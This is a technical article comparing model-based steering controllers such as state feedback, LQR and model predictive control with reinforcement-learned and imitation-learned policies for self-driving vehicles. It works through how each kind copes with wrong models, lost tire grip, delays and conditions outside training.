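# Learned and Model-Based Steering Controllers Under Changed Driving Conditions

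## Steering controllers and the ways driving conditions change

A self-driving vehicle steers by a rule, called the controller, that takes in measurements of the vehicle and its path and returns a steering command many times a second, often with a throttle or brake command. The vehicle it acts on, real or simulated, is called the plant. Engineers can derive a controller from equations for the vehicle's motion, which gives a model-based controller, or train a function, usually a neural network, until its commands drive the vehicle well, which gives a policy. Either kind can steer accurately in the conditions its designers prepared it for, but roads, loads, sensors and traffic change, and a wet bend or a full trunk may fall outside those conditions.

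### The controller's place in the driving system

In *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles*, Paden, Čáp and colleagues (2016) divide a driverless car's decisions into four layers. A route planner chooses the roads. A behavioral layer chooses the next maneuver, such as a lane change, and a motion planner turns that maneuver into a path clear of obstacles. A feedback controller then sets the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the vehicle on the path. In Sabaa and Emam's *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following* (2026), the planner also supplies a reference speed for each point on the path, and most of the controllers below assume similar input.

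Planner and controller usually run at different rates. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, used a 10 Hz planner and a 100 Hz controller. The planner needs time to search through many possible motions, while the controller has to correct errors before they grow. The controller typically ignores obstacles and relies on the planner for a safe path, so poor tracking is not always caused by the controller. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, tested controllers on a one-tenth-scale car, with the planner passing them only a path, and note that grid-based planners can produce bends tighter than a car can turn.

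### The state and the bicycle model

Four numbers, which together form the state, describe the vehicle's situation well enough for most steering laws. The lateral error d is the sideways distance from the path, positive to the left. The heading error α is the angle between the direction the vehicle points and the direction of the path. The steering angle δ is the angle of the front wheels, and v is the forward speed. The curvature κ describes the path and equals one divided by the radius of the bend.

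The bicycle model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, joins them by a rigid link of length L (the wheelbase), and assumes that neither wheel slips sideways. In the form that Sabaa and Emam use, the lateral error changes at the rate v sin α, and the heading error changes at the rate v tan δ / L minus the rate at which the path itself turns. For small angles, and for a lateral error much smaller than the radius of the bend, this reduces to

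d′ = vα

α′ = vδ/L − vκ

where the prime marks a rate of change in time. By the first equation, a car that points slightly to the left of its path drifts left, and drifts faster at higher speed. By the second, the heading error grows whenever the turn that the wheels produce differs from the turn that the path requires. The two turns balance when δ = Lκ. A car with a wheelbase of 4 m on a bend of 40 m radius therefore needs a steering angle of 0.1 rad, or about six degrees.

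The effect of a steering error grows with the square of the speed, which neither equation shows on its own. Combined at constant speed, the two equations give a sideways acceleration of v²ε/L for a small constant error ε in the steering angle. An error of 0.02 rad, just over one degree, held for two seconds, takes the 4 m car a quarter of a meter off its path at 5 m/s and one meter off at 10 m/s.

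The model leaves out mass, friction and delay. Paden and colleagues consider it suitable for parking and ordinary urban driving, where inertia matters little. It also lets the wheels jump instantly to a new angle, but a simple fix is to treat the steering rate as the command and limit it. Sabaa and Emam set the limit at 0.4 rad/s. Representing sideways slip requires a larger model that includes the vehicle's mass, its resistance to rotation, and tire forces that rise with slip only up to a peak.

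### Controller families

Geometric controllers are the simplest. Pure pursuit picks a point on the path at a set lookahead distance ℓ and steers along the circular arc through it. The arc has curvature 2 sin η / ℓ, where η is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the point. The Stanley controller comes from Stanford University's entry in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, an off-road race for driverless vehicles. It measures the lateral error at the front axle and sets δ = −α − arctan(kd/v), so that the wheels point back toward the path. The designer chooses ℓ or k beforehand, and the vehicle evaluates one formula at each step. Three geometric controllers needed less than half a millisecond per command on average on the small onboard computer that Saeed and colleagues used. A lookahead smooths out small wiggles in the path, while Stanley follows them more closely.

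State feedback multiplies each error by a constant, called the gain, and adds the results. Sabaa and Emam set the steering rate to −K₁d − K₂α − K₃δ, plus a term for the curvature of the path. They chose how quickly errors should decay at 5 m/s and solved for the gains, which came to 3, 19 and 9. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) has the same form but gets its gains from an optimization. The designer assigns weights to squared errors and squared steering effort, then solves a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, for the gains that minimize the weighted total for a linear model. With either method, the gains are computed before driving, so the vehicle performs only a few multiplications. Because the model depends on speed, each set of gains suits one speed, and designers commonly store the gains as a function of speed, which is called gain scheduling. In Sabaa and Emam's schedule, halving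 the speed doubles the heading gain and quadruples the lateral gain.

Model predictive control (MPC) runs the optimization in the vehicle. Gadgil and Tomar (2026) describe the standard version in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles*. The designer fixes a model, a set of cost weights, limits on states and commands, and a horizon, which is the number of future steps to consider. At each step, the controller measures the state, searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest predicted cost over the horizon, applies the first command and discards the rest. Sabaa and Emam predict 50 steps of 0.1 s, so their controller can begin slowing for a bend up to five seconds ahead. Their controller is a nonlinear MPC (NMPC) because it uses the full bicycle equations. With a linear model, linear limits and a quadratic cost, the search is a standard problem that solvers handle quickly.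 The nonlinear version is slower, and Sabaa and Emam's took 16 ms per command on average even after they compiled it for speed. *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026) notes as drawbacks that MPC typically requires an accurate model, online computation and careful tuning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) learns the controller, called the policy, by trial and error instead of deriving it. At each step, the policy receives an observation, which may contain only part of the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and returns an action. The simulator then produces the next state and a reward, a number that scores that step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less.

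The observation in Sabaa and Emam's policy includes the four state variables, the local curvature and reference speed, the speed error and the progress along the path. Their preferred version adds the curvature and reference speed 5, 15 and 30 m ahead as a substitute for the horizon of an MPC. The actions are a steering rate and an acceleration. The reward increases with progress and decreases with lateral error, speed error, steering, acceleration and energy use, with a one-time penalty for leaving a corridor that extends about 5 m to either side. They trained the network for 450,000 simulated steps with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. DDPG, the other algorithm that appears repeatedly in this literature, trains a second network to estimate the future reward of each action and shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates.

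The network's weights stay fixed after training. While driving, the policy computes each command with one pass through the network, which took 0.4 ms in this case, and uses neither a search nor a reward. It responds to unfamiliar situations using weights that were trained on other situations.

Imitation learning uses a demonstrator in place of a reward. The designer records the observations and commands of a human driver or another controller, and trains a network to reproduce the commands. The vehicle then runs the network without the demonstrator, as it would an RL policy. Gadgil and Tomar list work by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, on imitation for planning and on imitation combined with RL. The demonstrator can also be model-based. *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (2025) uses as its demonstrator a predictive controller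 combined with a PID controller, which responds to an error, its running total and its rate of change.

Some controllers combine these families. In *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, a PPO policy chooses the lookahead distance and a steering gain, and the pure pursuit formula still computes the steering command.

### Kinds of changed conditions

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was prepared for and those it meets in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by splitting one step of interaction into factors. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward, they write

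p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

and count as a shift any change in at least one mechanism behind these factors. Under this definition, a car that wanders into unfamiliar states through its own mistakes, on the same road and with the same tires, has not undergone a shift. Five kinds of change matter most for steering.

A change in the vehicle's dynamics alters p(s′ | s, a), so the same command from the same state has a different result. On ice, a given steering angle turns the car less. Added mass also changes the dynamics, and *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of a change that can substantially degrade a policy trained on the nominal vehicle. Differences in actuators are a third source of change. The steering servo on the small car of Saeed and colleagues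 has a time constant of 0.16 s, so the wheels complete about 63% of a commanded change in that time. A full-size car with the same lag would travel 2.4 m in 0.16 s at 15 m/s. If a policy were trained in a simulator with instant steering, its commands would take effect later on such a car than they did in training. For a pure delay, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites earlier work that adds the commands sent during the delay to the state.

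The path and the speed can change while the vehicle stays the same. Sabaa and Emam trained their policy on a straight road and on one S-curve 52 m long, with a tightest radius of about 9 m and a top speed of 8 m/s. A highway bend taken at 25 m/s is a gentler curve, but the speed is far outside the training range.

The initial state can change even when the path does not. The same policy was trained to recover from starts up to 1.5 m to the side of the path, so a start 4 m to the side would be outside its training range, even on the S-curve used in training.

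Changes in sensing affect p(o | s), so the same true position yields a different reading. During part of its training, Sabaa and Emam's policy received random noise equivalent to about 10 cm of lateral error. A positioning receiver that errs by half a meter would exceed this. Such changes can be hard to notice from the readings alone. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a vehicle that used to start on the left 70% of the time now starts on the right 70% of the time, but its camera has also become mirrored, so the camera still outputs "left" exactly as often as before.

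Other traffic also changes, and for a single car, the other drivers are part of the dynamics. Lubars, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging*, studied a car merging onto a highway from a ramp while the vehicles on the highway brake or accelerate in response. Their example of a shift is a traffic pattern not seen in training.

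The remaining factors matter less here. A new reward would change a trained policy's score but not its steering. A change in implementation, such as running the network at lower numerical precision on the car's computer, can alter the steering commands, but Wibowo and colleagues found no tests of this, or of changed sensing, in the studies they selected for comparison. They also distinguish changes that occur between training and use from those that occur during a drive, such as a dry road turning wet. They mainly warn against general claims of robustness, because a policy that copes with one kind of shift may still fail under another.

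Domain randomization, a common precaution, varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy works across a range of vehicle dynamics. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes researchers varying tire friction before moving a drifting policy onto a one-tenth-scale car.

### What a model-based controller has in place of a training set

A model-based controller has no training set, but it can still leave the range in which its model describes the vehicle. To find this range for the bicycle model, Polack and colleagues compared the steering angle the model predicts for a bend at various speeds with the angle needed in a detailed simulation that includes tire slip. They concluded that the two agree as long as the lateral acceleration v²/R stays below 0.5μg, where v is the vehicle's speed, R the radius of the bend, μ the friction coefficient of the road and g the acceleration of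 gravity.

The limit changes with the weather. On a bend of 50 m radius, it allows about 56 km/h on a dry road with μ = 1, but only about 31 km/h on a slippery one with μ = 0.3. A controller with a fixed model and a fixed maximum speed could therefore exceed the limit when the road becomes slippery. Gadgil and Tomar note that a conventional MPC also tends to leave out wind, road slope, sensor delay and actuator dynamics.

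A steering controller can fail outside the conditions it was tuned for, even when its model is adequate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration*, the model-based demonstrator steered acceptably on the track and at the speed it was tuned for. At other speeds it left the track, which the paper attributes partly to an oversimplified model and inaccurate parameters. Saeed and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier comparison by Dominguez and colleagues, where a Stanley controller tuned for low speed became unstable in simulation above 25 km/h and needed separate tuning.

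The two kinds of controller thus have comparable limits, but designers learn about them differently. Some limits of model-based controllers, such as the bound on lateral acceleration, follow from physics and can be written down in advance. The designer of a learned policy can list the conditions that occurred in training, but has to test how the policy behaves beyond them. Gains and cost weights fall in between, because their quality depends largely on how long someone spent adjusting them and on which roads. Comparing a policy with a badly tuned controller may therefore reveal little about either approach. Rokonuzzaman and colleagues, whose work Saeed and colleagues review, addressed this problem by tuning all seven of their controllers with the same automatic search and objective.

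## How model-based steering responds when its model is wrong

A model-based controller also measures what the car does, so it can correct many of its model's errors while driving. In the examples below, a wrong wheelbase makes the car about ten centimeters less accurate, while a wrong friction coefficient sends it off the road.

### Feedback with a wrong wheelbase

The state feedback law of Sabaa and Emam, with its gains fixed at their values for v = 5 m/s and L = 4 m, sets the steering rate to

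u = −3d − 19α − 9δ + 9κL̂

where L̂ is the wheelbase that the designer assumed. The first three terms respond to measurements. The last term is a feedforward term, which supplies the steering that the bend should need before any error appears. Fixing the gains instead of scheduling them by speed shows what happens to a controller tuned at one speed.

Combining this law with the bicycle equations from the previous section gives a linear system with the characteristic polynomial

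λ³ + 9λ² + (19v/L)λ + 3v²/L

where L is the true wheelbase. Errors die out if every root of the polynomial has a negative real part. At the design values the roots are −1.5, −2.5 and −5, so even the slowest part of an error shrinks by 63% in two thirds of a second.

The Routh test determines stability without solving for the roots. A cubic λ³ + aλ² + bλ + c with positive coefficients is stable exactly when ab > c. For this law, the condition is 9 × 19v/L > 3v²/L. The wheelbase L cancels, leaving v < 57 m/s, so no error in the assumed wheelbase can make the law unstable.

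An error in the assumed wheelbase leaves the car offset from its path on bends. In steady cornering the heading error and steering rate are zero and the steering angle is κL, so the control law reduces to d = 3κ(L̂ − L), where d is the offset, L̂ is the assumed wheelbase and L is the true one. If the designer assumed 4.4 m for a car with a 4 m wheelbase, an error of 10%, then on a bend with κ = 0.1 per meter, a radius of 10 m, the car would settle 0.12 m to the inside of its path. Without feedback, the same error would keep the wheels turned 0.04 rad too far, and at 5 m/s the car would be about two meters off its path after four seconds and still drifting.

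Speed affects this law more than wheelbase does. At 20 m/s the roots are −4 and −2.5 ± 8.3i, so the car weaves from side to side about every 0.76 s, and each swing is 15% as large as the one before. At 40 m/s each swing is 60% as large as the one before, and at 57 m/s (about 205 km/h) the weaving never stops. The 57 m/s figure applies only to the no-slip model with steering that responds instantly.

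### The margins of LQR

In its classical form, LQR guarantees stability despite some model errors, provided the model is linear and in continuous time and the controller measures the full state. The car stays stable if its steering has at least half the modeled effect, with no upper limit, or if the control loop has up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag. Sixty degrees is a sixth of a cycle, so a loop whose gain falls to one at 10 rad/s tolerates about 0.1 s of delay.

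The factor of one half and the 60 degrees both come from one property of LQR gains. Engineers plot the loop's response to each frequency as a point in the complex plane, and the loop is on the edge of instability when the curve these points form passes through −1. LQR gains keep the whole curve outside a circle of radius one around −1, and the geometry of that circle gives both numbers.

The law in the worked example has no such guarantee, because Sabaa and Emam chose its roots directly. If the steering has g times its modeled effect, the Routh test shows that the law is stable only if g > v/57, where v is the speed in m/s. The steering could lose 91% of its effect at 5 m/s before the law became unstable, but only 30% at 40 m/s. An LQR designed for 40 m/s would tolerate a loss of up to 50%.

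A car's sensors rarely measure its full state. Sideways velocity, for example, usually comes from a filter that runs a model of the car and corrects it with sensor readings. Combining LQR with the optimal filter for random noise gives an LQG controller, which loses LQR's guaranteed margins. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed this with an example that has only two state variables and whose margins can be made arbitrarily small. The filter predicts the effect of each command with the same wrong model as the controller, so an error in modeling the steering distorts both the estimated state and the response to it. Particular LQG designs can still have good margins, but engineers have to check each one.

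### When the tires run out of grip

A car taking a bend of curvature κ at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ, and the tires can supply at most μg. On a radius of 20 m, this limits the speed to 13.3 m/s at μ = 0.9 and to 7.7 m/s at μ = 0.3. Polack and colleagues give a stricter bound of 0.5μg, above which the no-slip equations stop being accurate, even though the tires don't run out of grip until μg.

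Suppose a controller assumes μ = 0.9 and enters this bend at 12 m/s when μ is really 0.3. Staying on the path requires a lateral acceleration of 7.2 m/s², but the tires can supply only 2.9 m/s². The tightest arc the car can drive has a radius of 49 m, and after one second the car is about two meters wide of its path. Feedback does not help, because the controller responds to the growing lateral error by turning the wheels further, which adds no sideways force beyond the peak of the tire curve and may reduce it.

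The car could have slowed down earlier. Braking from 12 to 7.7 m/s at μ = 0.3 takes at least 14 m, even if the tires use all their grip for braking. The controller would therefore need information about the low friction before the bend, when the lateral error is still zero.

Sabaa and Emam deal with this by choosing reference speeds that keep the sideways acceleration at or below 2.5 m/s², which a road with μ = 0.3 can just supply. On the 20 m bend, this means about 7 m/s in all weather, roughly half of what a dry road allows. The cap applies only to the planned speed, and in their simulations the state feedback and Stanley controllers exceeded 2.5 m/s² when they overshot and steered back sharply.

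### One step of model predictive control

*Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2025) includes an example small enough to work through by hand. A vehicle on a track is at distance x from its target, and each command u, between −1 and 1, should move it by u. The controller plans two steps ahead and minimizes half the sum of the squared distances and squared commands.

- **Predict.** From x = 1, the model gives the positions 1 + u₀ and 1 + u₀ + u₁ for any two commands.
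- **Optimize.** The cost is lowest for the commands −0.6 and −0.2, which should bring the vehicle to 0.4 and then to 0.2.
- **Apply.** The controller sends −0.6 and discards −0.2.
- **Repeat.** It measures the new position and plans again from there.

If the real vehicle moves twice as far as the model predicts, it lands at −0.2 instead of 0.4. The next plan starts from −0.2, and its first command, 0.12, moves the vehicle to 0.04. The error has fallen from 1 to 0.04 in two steps, even though the model is still wrong by a factor of two. Near the target, the error shrinks for any response up to 3⅓ times the modeled one. Beyond that, the vehicle overshoots so far that the error grows, although the command limits keep its motion bounded. The upper limit on the response is finite, unlike that of LQR in continuous time, because each command acts for a whole step before the next measurement.

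### What is proved about nonlinear MPC

With a nonlinear model, this self-correction can fail completely. In *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003) constructed controllers that are stable when their model is exact, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep them from reaching the target. Their examples either limit the state or combine a short horizon with a condition on where the plan must end. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) note in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* that linear MPC with a quadratic cost and linear limits does not have this problem.

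For nonlinear MPC, Allan and colleagues proved robustness under four main assumptions. The model and the costs are continuous. The commands have fixed limits, but the state has no hard limits. The cost of each step grows with the distance from the target. Every plan ends in a region around the target where a simpler controller is known to keep the vehicle and reduce the cost. Then, for any set of starting states with bounded cost, the vehicle ends up near the target if disturbances and measurement errors are small enough, and smaller errors leave it nearer. Engineers call this inherent robustness because the controller has it without being specially designed for it. The proof also covers a solver that stops early, if it starts from a workable plan and never returns a worse one.

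The theorem shows that the controller can tolerate disturbances up to some size, but it does not give that size for a particular car. More recent work gives more explicit bounds. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) derives limits on model error that hold for every horizon length, so a longer horizon need not make the controller more fragile, even though prediction errors accumulate along it. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) expresses the limit as an allowable amount of model error. Up to that amount, the vehicle remains stable, although it may track worse than it would with the correct model.

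These results usually guarantee only that the vehicle ends up near the target. Kuntz and Rawlings prove that it converges to the target itself for small enough model errors when the cost is quadratic, the model is differentiable and the target remains a steady state of the real vehicle. In the wheelbase example, the last condition holds on a straight road, because a car on its path with straight wheels stays there whatever its wheelbase, so the tracking error vanishes. On a bend, the required steering angle, κL, depends on the wheelbase, so an offset remains.

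Offset-free MPC removes such offsets by adding a constant disturbance to the model and estimating it from the measurements. The controller uses this estimate to find the steady steering command the bend needs. *Offset-free model predictive control* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) gave the first general stability results for the nonlinear version under model mismatch.

### Robust MPC

Robust MPC assumes a bound on the disturbances and plans so that the vehicle respects its limits for every disturbance within the bound. Tube MPC is a common form, which Wischnewski and colleagues have applied to an autonomous race car. As *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes it, the controller plans states x̄ and commands ū for an undisturbed vehicle and then applies

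u = ū + K(x − x̄)

where x is the measured state and K is a fixed gain that pulls the vehicle back toward the plan. The possible deviations form a tube around the plan, and the plan keeps far enough from every limit for the whole tube to fit.

In the example of the vehicle on a track, suppose each step adds a disturbance of up to 0.1 and K = −0.6. At each step, the feedback reduces the deviation to 40% of its size and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the deviation never exceeds 0.17. The feedback may need up to 0.1 of command in either direction, which leaves the plan with commands between −0.9 and 0.9. *Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties* (2026) gives the general form of this rule. For nonlinear models, *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does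 too, and the vehicle stays within its limits throughout.

As the bound on disturbances grows, maintaining the guarantee requires reserving more of the command range for feedback, which leaves less for the plan. With disturbances of up to 1, the feedback could need the entire range. Designers have to choose the bound in advance and, according to Allan and colleagues, often choose it conservatively. On a slippery bend, a tube around a plan made for dry asphalt helps only if the bound already allows for the lost grip.

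### Adaptive MPC

Adaptive MPC corrects its model while the vehicle drives. In *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Kohler, 2026), the controller compares the measured state with its one-step prediction after each step. It then adjusts its estimate of each unknown parameter in proportion to the prediction error and to that parameter's influence on the prediction. If the result falls outside a known range, the controller moves it back inside. It then plans as if the new estimates were exact, which is what "certainty-equivalent" means.

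Suppose again that the vehicle responds twice as strongly as the model predicts. The command was −0.6, the prediction was 0.4 and the measurement was −0.2, so the prediction error is also −0.6. With a step size of one, the estimated response rises from 1 to 1 + (−0.6)(−0.6) = 1.36. The next command is only about 0.1, because the vehicle is already close to its target, and the estimate rises by just 0.007. Small commands provide little information about the response, so driving on a straight road provides little information about the tires before the next bend.

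Kohler's guarantee bounds the accumulated tracking error, not the error in the parameter estimates. The bound depends on the initial errors, the noise, the disturbances and how much the parameters change over time. The model must be linear in its unknown parameters. The uncertainty can be arbitrarily large for systems that settle by themselves, but must be small enough for others. These others include a car following a path, because with straight wheels and a small heading error it drifts steadily away. Kohler tested the method in simulation on a chain of masses and springs and on a quadrotor drone. Most earlier adaptive schemes with guarantees used robust MPC and shrank its uncertainty bounds with data, so they also needed small uncertainty.

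For cars, the unknowns are typically the mass and the cornering stiffness, which is the sideways force a tire produces per unit of slip. Gadgil and Tomar describe estimating the stiffness from sideways acceleration and turning rate. They also review a controller by Liu and colleagues that estimates road friction and adjusts its tire slip limit accordingly. This directly addresses the failure on the slippery bend, but only if the estimate is good before the car has to brake.

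### No solution, a late solution and tuning at one speed

MPC can fail because no allowed plan satisfies its constraints. In the example of the vehicle on a track, Kuntz and Rawlings require each plan to end within a distance of 1 from the target after two commands. If a gust pushes the vehicle to 3.2, no pair of allowed commands can bring it that close, so the solver returns no plan. The same can happen when a car has already slid across a lane boundary that the controller treats as a hard limit. Allan and colleagues replace limits on the state with penalties steep enough to keep the solver's plans within those limits whenever possible. The controller then always has a command to send, but nothing guarantees that the car stays in its lane.

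A controller can also compute its command too late. The first version of Sabaa and Emam's NMPC was supposed to send a command every 100 ms, but it took 118 ms on average and up to 165 ms to compute one. Compiling the code reduced the maximum to 31 ms. The steering law in the worked example becomes unstable with a delay of 140 ms at 5 m/s or 60 ms at 20 m/s, so a delay of 118 ms would destabilize it only at the higher speed. Sensors add further delay, typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds according to Gadgil and Tomar.

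An MPC's weights and model also suit the speed at which they were tuned. Gain scheduling is possible here too, for example with one version of the controller for 0–30 km/h and another for 30–60 km/h. Gadgil and Tomar consider gain scheduling too limited to use alone for path tracking, because it cannot respond to conditions outside the schedule, such as a sudden change in friction.

### Better predictions without better tracking

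In *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing*, Jank, Piccinini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more accurate model gives better steering. They used a detailed simulation of a full-size race car on a circuit in Abu Dhabi. An MPC planned the accelerations, a feedforward model predicted the steering angle they required, and feedback corrected the remaining error. They changed only the feedforward model.

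The baseline model took the steering angle the car would need if its tires did not slip and added a fixed amount per unit of sideways acceleration. This constant was a compromise between speeds, and the predicted angle was about 30% too large in a bend at 55 m/s and about 25% too small in one at 20 m/s. The second model, which the paper introduces, let the added steering vary with speed and acceleration, using a polynomial with four coefficients. The other two models were neural networks, one with a structure based on vehicle dynamics. Jank and colleagues fitted the polynomial and both networks to 26 laps driven with the baseline.

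On a recorded lap excluded from the training data, the polynomial reduced the root mean square error of the predicted steering angle by 17% relative to the baseline, and the networks reduced it by 39% and 40%. When the models steered the car, however, the polynomial achieved the fastest lap, 57.7 s, followed by the baseline with 57.9 s and both networks with 58.2 s. The researchers also raised the planned accelerations until the car strayed more than 2.2 m from its path. The car reached the highest accelerations with the polynomial and the second highest with the baseline. Retraining the networks on their own laps cut their lap time by 0.15 s, but they were still slower than the other two models.

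Jank and colleagues attribute the result to behavior under braking. The baseline and the polynomial predict too much steering there, so the car turns in early and cuts the corner slightly. The planned accelerations come from a simplified model and do not quite match the path, so following them more accurately does not keep the car closer to it. The two errors partly cancelled, and a better steering model removed only the first. Lap times differed by less than one percent on one simulated circuit, and the road and the car stayed the same throughout. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about changed conditions, but it does show that ranking steering models by their errors on recorded data can give the wrong order.

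Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE*, found that the model had a much larger effect. They simulated a 1:43-scale race car on a track absent from the training data, using three models in which a neural network estimates the coefficients of the vehicle equations. The Deep Pacejka Model learns tire forces, and the Deep Dynamics Model learns tire and drivetrain coefficients. The researchers' own Enhanced Physics Model adds the shift of weight between the axles and actuator lag. Three NMPC versions each drove at eleven noise levels. At every level above zero, the simulation also included a 20 ms steering delay, crosswind, 5% more mass and 10% less friction. The table gives the number of failed runs out of eleven.

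| Controller | Deep Pacejka | Deep Dynamics | Enhanced Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal NMPC | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Robust NMPC | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive NMPC | 8 | 3 | 0 |

These counts come from the run-by-run results and add up to 18 failures for the Deep Pacejka Model, although the paper's text gives 19. With adaptive NMPC, the paper reports a lap time of 12.99 s for the Deep Pacejka Model and 5.82 s for the Enhanced Physics Model. The first figure is high largely because it averages three completed laps of 7.0 to 8.1 s with eight failures, each counted as 15 s.

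With the Deep Pacejka Model, the robust and adaptive controllers did worse than the plain one. Neither fully implements the method it is named after. The robust controller lacks the guarantee of a true tube-based controller, and it keeps an extra margin of at least 0.10 m from the edge of a track that extends only 0.23 m on either side of its center. The adaptive controller updates only three drivetrain coefficients, so it cannot correct an error in the tire forces. With the Enhanced Physics Model, the same adaptive controller was the fastest at every noise level.

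In these runs, however, the controller's model was also used to simulate the car, apart from the added disturbances. A failure with the Deep Pacejka Model may therefore mean that this version of the car is harder to drive. In a smaller test, Ali and colleagues always simulated the car with the Enhanced Physics Model and changed only the controller's model. The controllers with the other two models strayed further from the racing line and left the track in tight bends.

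## Why learned controllers fail outside their training conditions

A learned policy also uses feedback, since it bases each command on the latest measurements. But it learns how to respond to errors during training, so whether it corrects an unfamiliar error depends on what the training covered. Researchers give several overlapping explanations for failures outside that range. Driving experiments provide good evidence for two of them, compounding error in imitation learning and a lack of exposure during training. A mathematical bound and some evidence from a physical car support a third, changed dynamics. Exploited simulator errors, unobserved friction, network extrapolation and rewards without safety margins are also plausible causes, but for steering they have been tested only indirectly or not at all.

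### Compounding error in imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy on the states that the demonstrator visited. If the demonstrator kept the car within a few centimeters of its path, the policy imitates well within that range. But one slightly wrong command can move the car 30 cm to the side, where the data contain no example of steering back. The next command is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further.

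Ross and Bagnell bounded how much a learned policy's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's when each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let T be the number of steps and ε the probability that the policy's command differs from the demonstrator's, measured on states the demonstrator visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound as T²ε. With T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds at ten commands per second, and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 100. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε = 0.1.

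The square comes from how long a mistake lasts. Suppose the first wrong command takes the car off the road for all the remaining steps. In drives of 1,000 steps, this happens just under 10% of the time, and the car spends an average of about 48 steps off the road across all drives.

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to supply the missing examples. The demonstrator drives first, and the designer trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, the demonstrator gives the correct command for each state it reaches, and the designer retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant that does not grow with T. ε is the error rate on states that the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over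 afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound falls from 100 to 0.1 plus the constant. If one mistake can put the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses this advantage.

One test of DAgger was to steer a kart in a racing video game, on a track without barriers. With plain imitation, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps a human demonstrated, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off.

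The method is difficult for a human demonstrator. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that the human has to label every state the policy visits, including states a good driver would never reach. People who give commands without controlling the car also tend to respond late and overcorrect. An MPC is a more convenient demonstrator because a computer can calculate its command for any recorded state.

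### Imitating a continuous steering command

The T²ε bound counts a command as correct only if it equals the demonstrator's. A network that outputs a continuous steering angle almost never matches exactly, so ε is close to one and the bound is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous commands, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. The result covers smooth, deterministic, memoryless policies that learn only from demonstrations. In a simulation of one such system, sending no command eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

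The researchers constructed these systems as worst cases, but the state feedback law from the previous section shows how the same thing could happen in steering. That law contains the term −3d, where d is the lateral error. Suppose the demonstrator never strays more than 1 cm from the path and the policy learns +0.3d instead. On the demonstrator's states, the two steering rates differ by at most 0.033 rad/s, less than a tenth of the 0.4 rad/s limit. But at 5 m/s the learned policy's characteristic polynomial has a root at +0.077, so the lateral error doubles about every nine seconds.

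A demonstration that started one meter to the side would have revealed the mistake, because the two steering rates differ by 3.3 rad/s there. Simchowitz and colleagues proved more generally that plain imitation works if the demonstrator stabilizes the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also treats compounding error as a stability problem, where stability means how strongly the system amplifies small disturbances.

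*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation learning on a small physical car driving around an indoor track at 0.15 m/s. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units learned to reproduce the steering of a model predictive controller (MPC). The lateral RMSE was 4.2 cm for the MPC, 5.7 cm for plain imitation and 4.7 cm for imitation with DAgger.

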